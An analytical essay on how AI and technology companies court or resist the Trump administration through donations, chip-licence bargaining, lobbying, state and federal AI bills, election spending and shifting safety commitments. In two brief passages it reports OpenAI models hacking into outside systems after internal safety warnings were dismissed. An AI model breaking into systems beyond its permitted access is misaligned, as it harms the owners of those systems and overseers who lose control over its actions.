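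At a White House dinner in September 2025, Sam Altman thanked Trump for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation President". In 2016 he had called Trump unfit for the office. Altman said in January 2025 that watching Trump more carefully had changed his mind. The change may have been sincere, but it came just as Trump returned to power. At the same dinner, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028. A microphone then caught him telling Trump that he "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". Zuckerberg later said he had been choosing between two real estimates for different periods.

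### Campaign money

Technology companies and their executives have given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee allied with him, according to an August 2026 Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, so the others probably gave around $50 million. About half of that came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025.

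MAGA Inc. does not depend on AI money. It had raised $449.4 million by mid-October 2026, and PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* lists its biggest donors as Foris Dax, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, and the casino heiress Miriam Adelson. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) found repeated cases of donors who were seeking favourable treatment from the administration or had recently received it. To show that the gifts made a difference, we would also need to know how often companies that gave nothing got what they wanted.

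Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tighter regulation of the industry, published a larger total in April 2026. It said "Big Tech" had spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans. The group left $1 million from Safra Catz of Oracle out of its sum, but that error is negligible and matters less than what the group counted.

| Part of Public Citizen's total | Amount |
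| --- | --- |
| Election spending by Musk and his companies | $361m |
| Election spending by Jeffrey and Janine Yass | $116m |
| Election spending by everyone else | $68m |
| Gifts, sponsorship, a film deal and lawsuit settlements | $73m |
| Inauguration | $35m |

Musk and the Yasses account for 73% of the total, which is about $176 million without them. Jeffrey Yass is a trader whose firm invested early in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and he has funded conservative causes for years. Musk wanted Trump to win and then took a post in his government. Their donations don't look much like a company's attempts to placate an official out of fear.

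That smaller figure is too low, though, because Public Citizen wrote its report before anyone had published the size of most ballroom gifts. The Tech Oversight Project counts over $126 million in ballroom commitments from technology donors, at least $100 million of which Public Citizen could not have included. Some political money also never appears in public records. Fortune's *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45M to a pro-Trump group* (2026) reports that Oracle's co-founder gave about $45 million in 2024 to a non-profit that did not have to name its donors.

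Courting Trump did not help the biggest technology companies at first. After his inauguration he kept up the government's case to break up Meta, imposed tariffs that hurt Apple and restricted Nvidia's exports. But by December 2025 the companies had got almost everything they wanted, according to Khaleej Times' *From AI to chips, Big Tech is getting what it wants* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article. By then they had also announced $1.4 trillion of spending on American data centres and factories, which any president would have welcomed.

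### Nvidia's licences

Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models, but few companies have depended so visibly on one official's decision. Nvidia could not sell advanced chips in China without a licence, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market.

Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in early April 2025, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. News reports then said that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but the administration restricted it within days. It allowed sales that summer after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% share.

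Huang described the second bargain under oath in an interview on 1 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the transcript in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang said that Trump "started at 50 percent" and that he suggested 15% in response. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Huang accepted when Trump settled on 25%.

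In October 2025, between the two bargains, Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's ballroom. *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), from the small news site Novaknown, links to the testimony and quotes Huang as saying that "someone from the White House" had contacted his staff. The caller described what others had given, and Nvidia's board chose the top amount. NBC News, relying on one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside government. Huang said the gift and the licence were unrelated.

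There are at least four possible explanations for the H200 decision:

- **Courtship.** Trump made the decision himself, and Huang could talk to him directly. But the H20 episode shows that a dinner could not secure a licence by itself. Trump also said he would extend the H200 policy to AMD and Intel, so he was not rewarding Nvidia alone.
- **The policy argument.** Huang argued that if American companies left China, its developers would build on Chinese chips instead. He told Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, held a similar view.
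- **The payment.** Trump bargained over the percentage, so money was plainly part of the decision.
- **Diplomacy.** Trump had agreed a trade truce with China's president, Xi Jinping, five weeks earlier. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) links the decision to both the summit and Huang's lobbying.

The 25% fee is hard to reconcile with the policy argument. It does not remove any danger that H200s in China pose to the United States, and it discourages sales that are supposed to help the United States. Most likely, Huang's access let him make his argument to the president, the truce made the president receptive, and the fee secured his approval. No evidence shows that the ballroom gift changed the outcome.

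Nvidia nevertheless had an obvious reason to give. If a $25 million gift raised its chance of making $10 billion of sales by one percentage point, it gained $100 million in expected revenue, more than enough to cover the gift even after costs. Refusing might also have offended the man deciding on its licence. Huang told lawmakers it "didn't occur to me to say that it wasn't appropriate". Requests for gifts are troubling while a decision is pending because a company may pay without any threat or promise.

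The licence was worth less than Nvidia had hoped because China also had to approve the imports. China let in only limited numbers of H200s, and only from August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them.

Nvidia's ties to Trump have become closer since. Huang resigned in November 2026 over his personal conduct, and Trump says he "convinced" the board to take him back (CBS News, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board*). In his testimony, Huang said of the president, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," but added that he would do the same for lawmakers (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). Huang has openly criticised export controls, calling them a failure in May 2025,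 but he mostly targeted Biden's policy and praised Trump for changing course.

### Sacks and Amodei

Anthropic disagreed with the administration about chips and state AI laws. On 14 October 2025 Sacks replied to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was accusing Anthropic of frightening legislators into passing rules that would burden smaller competitors. He later accused it of using Democratic states to bring in "Woke AI".

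Dario Amodei answered a week later with the statement about how far Anthropic and the administration agreed. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said he "directly grovels to Trump" in it. There is some basis for this. Amodei began by strongly agreeing with Vice President JD Vance, mentioned a good conversation with Trump at an energy summit, and pointed out that former Trump officials advised his company. When he criticised chip sales to China, he cited two Republican senators who agreed with him and did not mention that Trump had recently allowed H20 sales.

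The other reading is that Amodei was correcting false claims. Some of Sacks's accusations could be checked, and Amodei answered them with facts. SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so it was unlikely to crush start-ups. A study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found an Anthropic model less politically biased than most competitors' models. The agreement Amodei expressed also predated his reply. Anthropic had welcomed much of Trump's AI plan when it came out in July, while asking for strict export controls. It had asked the White House to tighten those controls as early as March, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025).

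Amodei seems to have softened his tone but kept his positions. He still defended SB 53, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and called chip sales the "real risk" to American leadership. If he had dropped any of these positions, the case that this was appeasement would be strong. The softer tone did not protect Anthropic for long, since the Pentagon blacklisted it four months later.

Amodei's criticism of chip exports soon became much blunter. At Davos in January 2026, after Trump had approved the H200 sales, he called the policy "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so he was attacking a policy that benefited one of his backers. But Anthropic also stood to gain from export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Later in 2026, Capital Brief quoted him as still wanting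 chips kept "out of authoritarian hands".

### Minneapolis

Immigration enforcement is a better test of executives' willingness to criticise officials, because AI companies had little commercial reason to speak about it. Federal agents shot and killed two American citizens in Minneapolis in January 2026, Renee Good on the 7th and Alex Pretti, a nurse, on the 24th. Hours after Pretti's death, Cook and Amazon's Andy Jassy attended a White House screening of a film about Melania Trump that Amazon had paid $40 million for. They had presumably accepted the invitation before the shooting, so their attendance shows only that they did not cancel.

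Two days after Pretti's death, Amodei wrote on X about "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota". He also told NBC News that Americans had to defend democratic values at home, and noted that Anthropic had no contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

Altman instead told his staff, in a message that The New York Times obtained, that ICE was "going too far" and that Americans had a duty to push back against overreach. He also called Trump "a very strong leader" and said he hoped Trump would unite the country. An executive must expect a message to thousands of employees to leak, so this one was perhaps half public. It was still far more critical than his praise at the White House dinner, which suggests that he was being careful in public.

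Cook told Apple's employees that he was "heartbroken", called for de-escalation and said he had shared his views with the president. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, publicly called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful", but in the following days news outlets reported no public statement from his chief executive, Pichai, or from Zuckerberg or Jassy. Musk supported the crackdown, so he is not an example of silence out of fear.

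No official is known to have punished Altman, Amodei or Dean for these remarks. OpenAI signed its classified deal with the Pentagon a month later. Anthropic was blacklisted at the same time, but its contract dispute had begun the previous autumn. The lack of known punishment suggests that the executives who said nothing may have overestimated the danger, though Altman had taken care to praise Trump as well. The administration began withdrawing agents from Minneapolis in February. By then it was facing lawsuits, large protests and criticism from some Republicans, so the executives' remarks probably contributed little.

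### The case for quiet persuasion

An executive who says nothing publicly may be arguing hard in private. Trump often responds to public criticism by attacking the critic, but he listens to people he likes. On this view, an executive who denounces him gets brief good publicity but loses the chance to change his mind.

The best evidence for this comes from San Francisco. In October 2025 Trump called off a planned deployment of federal agents to the city and said that Huang and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had asked him to. Trump had also spoken to the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and may like to show that he does favours for powerful friends, but a public protest by the two executives would probably have achieved less. After Pretti's death, hundreds of technology workers cited this success in an open letter asking their chief executives to call the White House again.

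Most known successes of private access have been less public-spirited. Trump has said of Cook that he "would help him where I could", and Cook mainly wanted relief for Apple, such as tariff exemptions. Executives whose access depends on the president's friendship may also be reluctant to use it up on other people's problems. An executive who needs a chip licence this month has a good reason to put off raising immigration, and may have the same reason next month if the company needs another licence.

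Any executive who stays silent can also use quiet persuasion as an excuse, because outsiders can't check whether it happened. Cook's message to staff partly addressed this problem, because he told them he had raised the matter and others could later contradict him. Executives can sometimes combine private persuasion with public criticism. Anthropic publicly criticised the June export controls while its staff were in Washington negotiating to have the controls removed, and the Commerce Department still lifted them.

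Private persuasion leaves the public uninformed even when it succeeds. Americans knew in December 2025 that their government would take 25% of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. They did not learn how the president and Huang had arrived at that figure until a year later, when Congress questioned Huang under oath.

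## Lobbying over AI rules

Companies also lobby legislators and officials to make, change or drop laws and decisions, and spend money on elections to help or hurt candidates. A company that can block or soften a rule has no need to defy it later. Opposing a bill is also safer than refusing an order, because legislators expect companies to argue with them and a company that loses can still obey the law.

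In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that talks Congress out of a badly drafted bill has influenced policy but not captured it. An industry that benefits from a bad law it had no part in has not captured policy either. Capture is therefore hard to prove, particularly in AI, where people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

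### How companies influence AI policy

In 17 interviews in early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and other policy experts which channels of influence mattered most. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider at all, came up in 15 interviews. The experts' main example was the claim that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI warning the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri thinks the argument fails because a lead in AI lasts only months, so giving up safety rules gains very little. But the companies' worry has some basis, because if leads are that short, a rule that delays a company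 by a few months could erase its lead.

Companies can also set the agenda by regulating themselves first. Several experts mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company says what safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. California later required large developers to publish similar documents. This shows influence, but it is regulatory capture only if a different rule would have been better for the public.

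Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and briefings. One expert said legislators feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The same expert thought an apparent industry consensus had the strongest influence, which trade associations are well placed to create. Ten interviews covered the funding of academic research, and nine covered information management, in which companies withhold facts that officials need or publicise only flattering ones.

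Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The numbers also measure only how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Experts treated donations as important in only four interviews. One other expert expected donations to become important, and within two years they did.

Newer research identifies more channels of influence but has the same difficulty showing their effects. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for methods of corporate influence in news articles published around large international AI events. It found 27, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence that companies try these methods, but they rarely show that the methods changed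 a law. *The Closing Window* cites a newer method, in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics.

### What businesses tell regulators in public

When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone can submit written comments, which the agency must consider. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check.

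Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short ones and duplicates. They then used a language model to identify every source the comments cited, and compared groups of commenters, controlling for comment length.

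Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

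The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. More than half of commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citations. Only 10 of those 38 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little sign of industry capturing regulators with information. This is good evidence against the idea that companies flood the public record, but it doesn't show that they lack influence. The study counted every company that commented as a business, not just AI developers, and could not measure what regulators did with the comments. A company that can meet regulators privately has less need to cite evidence in a public comment. Companies that withhold information would also cite little, so the result is compatible with what Wei's experts described.

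### What the companies spend on federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. The 2026 figures below come from Fortune (2026), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and the campaign group Issue One, all of which used these reports.

| Company | January to March | April to June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $7.1m | nearly $6m |
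| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1m | $5.3m |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $2.0m |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m |

Microsoft spent about $3 million in the second quarter and Nvidia $1.25 million. Alphabet alone paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86.

The largest technology companies' lobbying spending has changed little. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), compared with $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). These companies also lobby on privacy, trade, tax and much else, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI. Spending by the younger companies is growing much faster. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

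Lobbying spending is still trivial for companies of this size. Anthropic's record quarterly spending on lobbying equalled about fifteen minutes of its revenue in the following quarter. These companies could easily spend ten times as much, so their lobbying is probably limited by how many officials there are to persuade and how much attention those officials will give.

Anthropic's lobbying closely followed its disputes with the government. In the first quarter, when the Pentagon blacklisted the company, its lobbying covered subjects including military procurement. In the second, when the Commerce Department restricted its models, the subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Part of the increase in its lobbying spending therefore resulted from its conflicts with officials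 rather than from an attempt to write the rules for everyone.

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own total should already include those fees. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

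Outside lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That was just under 5% of the $2.8 billion in fees that LegiList records for all outside lobbying firms. Lobbying disclosures leave out lobbying of state governments, advertising and grants to think tanks. They also omit much of the access that matters most, since an executive who only occasionally phones the president does not have to register as a lobbyist.

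### The fights over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic opposed the original version. Legislators then accepted several of Anthropic's proposed changes, including one that barred the state from suing over poor safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

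SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required less of developers. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI did not oppose it by name but asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had accepted similar federal or European commitments. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill, so neither company had to lead the opposition in its own name.

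New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised it as too broad and thought heavy fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Before signing the bill in December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the revised version.

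Of these three cases, the RAISE Act comes closest to capture, because the industry fought a strict bill and the governor weakened it after the legislature passed it. But matching California's law also spares companies from following two different sets of rules, and a governor could want that without any lobbying.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google pushed for the ban and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

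In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had all campaigned against state rules, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

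### The federal bills and Anthropic's draft

POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. In early December 2026 the newsletter Transformer singled out three proposals for regulating frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

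On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

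The leak is the most damaging evidence against Anthropic's claim to want strong rules. A risk that is certain to be catastrophic but a year away might not count as imminent, and a government would struggle to prove that a model is dangerous when only its developer fully understands it. The secrecy also fits Wei and colleagues' observation that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

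A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic thought only a modest bill could pass a Republican Congress. It also had an unusual reason to want a judge involved, since four months earlier officials had forced its best models offline with a letter that didn't explain why. A company that has been hurt by officials' discretion will want a new law to give them less of it, even if it sincerely wants regulation. But that doesn't explain the weak requirements for evaluators, or why Anthropic wanted to override state laws after opposing the state moratorium.

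### Election money

AI companies and their backers have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. OpenAI was not a main donor, but worried legislators may see little difference between its president's money and the company's.

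Meta set aside $65 million for candidates in state elections, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The company set up separate committees to help Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois, which suggests it cared more about AI policy than about party.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*, Longterm Wiki's summary of a CNBC report. Dario Amodei later gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC with similar aims (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants more AI oversight, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was exaggerating, but Leading the Future and Meta together had about nine times as much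 as Anthropic and Amodei gave.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him over his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use, instead of over AI, even though one of the committee's backers co-founded Palantir. This makes sense if the aim was to frighten other legislators, who might avoid sponsoring AI regulation for fear of making a rich enemy, even if they don't think voters dislike it.

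The money had mixed results in the spring primaries. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First Action backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. The primaries were a better test of the money's influence than the November general election, when most House seats are safe for one party. A high success rate would still be weak evidence that the money worked, since committees prefer to back candidates who are already ahead.

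The winners of November's midterms do not take their seats until January 2027, so the money cannot yet have changed how Congress votes through them. Members of the outgoing Congress still proposed strict bills despite the money.

### Weak rules or strict ones?

Critics accuse AI companies either of wanting weak rules so that they can do as they like, or of wanting strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks made the second accusation against Anthropic.

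The second charge goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this to AI. It argues that a few large companies gain a lot from a badly designed rule while everyone else loses a little, so the large companies put more effort into shaping it. Suppose a law costs any developer $5 million a year to follow. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion.

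Strict AI rules could in theory help large companies against smaller competitors, but few of the companies' positions fit that strategy. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly tried to weaken or block the strictest state bills, although they could have afforded to comply much more easily than a start-up. Anthropic supported SB 53, which largely exempts start-ups, and criticised the RAISE Act partly because of what it might do to smaller companies. The use of AI rules against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert thought the idea made little sense because a training run could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps small companies out.

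A milder version of the charge has more support. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, so that their competitors have to do it too. SB 53 largely wrote Anthropic's existing practice into law, since the company already published a safety policy. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic, so the company's support for it is weak evidence that it would accept a rule that harmed its interests.

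The charge that AI companies want weak rules fits the record better than their usual defence, which is that fifty different state laws would be unworkable and Congress should set one standard. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have removed state rules for ten years without replacing them with a federal standard. A company that only wanted uniform rules would have asked for the standard first.

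A company that wants weak rules can still be right about a particular bill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups other than AI companies could also capture a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could all lose income to AI, and might use the regulator to protect themselves. If so, some resistance from AI companies could serve the public.

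### Crossing states with Washington's support

AI companies were willing to fight a state without the president's help. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, when the White House had taken no public side, although several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. A year later, under Trump, some of the companies went from asking a governor to veto one bill to asking Congress to stop every state from enforcing its AI laws.

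xAI went further than its competitors. In December 2025, less than three weeks after Trump's order, it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. This is the clearest example of a company crossing a state with federal support. The support can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI, Google and Meta could have counted on the same help and did not bring similar lawsuits.

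OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful with California. For much of 2025 it was trying to turn its business into a more conventional company, and the state's attorney general, who oversees charities there, could have sued to stop it. He agreed not to in October. In August, OpenAI had sent a polite letter about SB 53 that asked for changes instead of a veto. A year earlier it had openly opposed SB 1047. The difference may be because SB 53 was a weaker bill, but a company that needs a state's permission is unlikely to fight a bill there itself when a trade association can do it.

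Anthropic, by contrast, supported California's law while the White House was attacking state regulation, and in 2026 it partnered with the state government while fighting the Pentagon. But its draft federal bill would have overridden some state laws, so even Anthropic did not defend the states' power to regulate in every case.

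## What these incentives do to safety commitments and policy positions

A company that needs goodwill from officials has a reason to adjust what it says and promises about safety. It may say less about dangers that officials don't want to hear about, or present safety as a matter of national security. It may offer voluntary promises instead of accepting laws, and bargain over its own limits. But it may keep a limit it has announced publicly, because it would lose the trust of customers and staff if it gave that limit up. It is hard to tell whether officials caused these effects, because competitors and investors often push companies in the same direction.

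### Playing down unwelcome risks

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An executive who wanted an export licence could easily conclude that warning of catastrophe would not help to get one. The administration's preference seems to have lasted. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms that President Trump offered AI companies that September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

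Within weeks of Vance's speech, Anthropic removed from its website the safety commitments it had made to the Biden White House in 2023. After a watchdog group noticed, Anthropic said it still stood by them and would add a section on how it was meeting them. No official is known to have asked for the removal, so at most Anthropic was acting on what it expected the administration to want. Google went further in March, telling the White House that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.

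Executives may also have become less worried because hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots by 2025 without a catastrophe, though the safety of weaker models is poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

After a short silence, Anthropic recommended through its research institute in June 2026 that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The president had ordered agencies to stop using its models four months earlier, and the company was preparing to list its shares.

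Some companies play down risks that officials don't know about. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Haste to release products explains this dismissal better than a wish to please the US government.

### Safety as national security

An official who dislikes the word "safety" may still support a safety measure if it is presented as a defence against China or terrorists. The British and American governments have dropped the word from the names of their own institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A company that wants governments to keep testing models has a reason to adopt their vocabulary.

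Anthropic had supported government testing of AI models under Biden, and in March 2025 it asked for much the same thing in terms that suited the new administration. When the White House requested ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to test American and foreign models for national security risks, and warned that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had answered most questions about biological weapons.

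When a company argues for a safety measure on national security grounds, officials may accept the argument but not the measure. If they see AI as a race against China, they can object to any rule that slows an American company. Problems that have little to do with foreign enemies, such as discrimination by automated systems, may also drop out of the discussion. But the security threats are real, and a company can emphasise them because it is worried about them.

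### What OpenAI asked for in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman warned a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He urged it to create an agency that would license the most capable models and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards.

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, dated 13 March 2025, proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share what they knew with the federal government and, in return, get relief from state AI rules. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Much of the submission was about staying ahead of China.

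These two positions don't strictly conflict, since a company can want one federal licence and no state rules. Altman more clearly reversed his earlier support for licensing in May 2025, when he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

The change of government may not fully explain OpenAI's change of position. The White House had invited companies to complain about regulation by asking for ways to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", but OpenAI was already resisting binding rules before Trump returned. It opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose models from automatically counting as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The request for licensing, made to senators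 who were alarmed by ChatGPT, may therefore have been the more deferential of its two positions.

Competition explains more of the change. In May 2023 OpenAI had the best model, and a licensing system would probably have slowed its competitors more than it slowed OpenAI. By March 2025 Google and Anthropic had caught up, and DeepSeek had released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best on many tests. By then, a licensing system would have delayed OpenAI but not its Chinese competitors.

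In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. If the company had been responding only to evidence of danger, it should have wanted stricter rules than it did in 2023.

The other companies' submissions suggest that they chose their language to suit the White House but still asked for what they wanted. Google also asked for federal law to override state AI laws, and complained that export rules burdened American cloud companies. Meta argued that the United States needed freely available models to beat China. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports and did not ask for relief from state laws. The companies used competition with China to argue for opposite policies, and each position suited the company's business. Google sells cloud computing abroad, Meta gave its models away, and Anthropic has no chips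 to sell and competes with Chinese developers.

OpenAI most likely shifted because competition changed its interests and the new administration made it easier to express them. Its tone changed again under the same president. In September 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems, Altman said OpenAI would delay listing its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. Accidents can therefore change what a company says about safety even when the government stays the same.

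### The White House accord

A voluntary promise gives an official something to announce and lets the company change its mind later. It can also make a law look unnecessary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the best test of whether such promises affect what companies do. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

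The signatories, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
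2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws may eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding".

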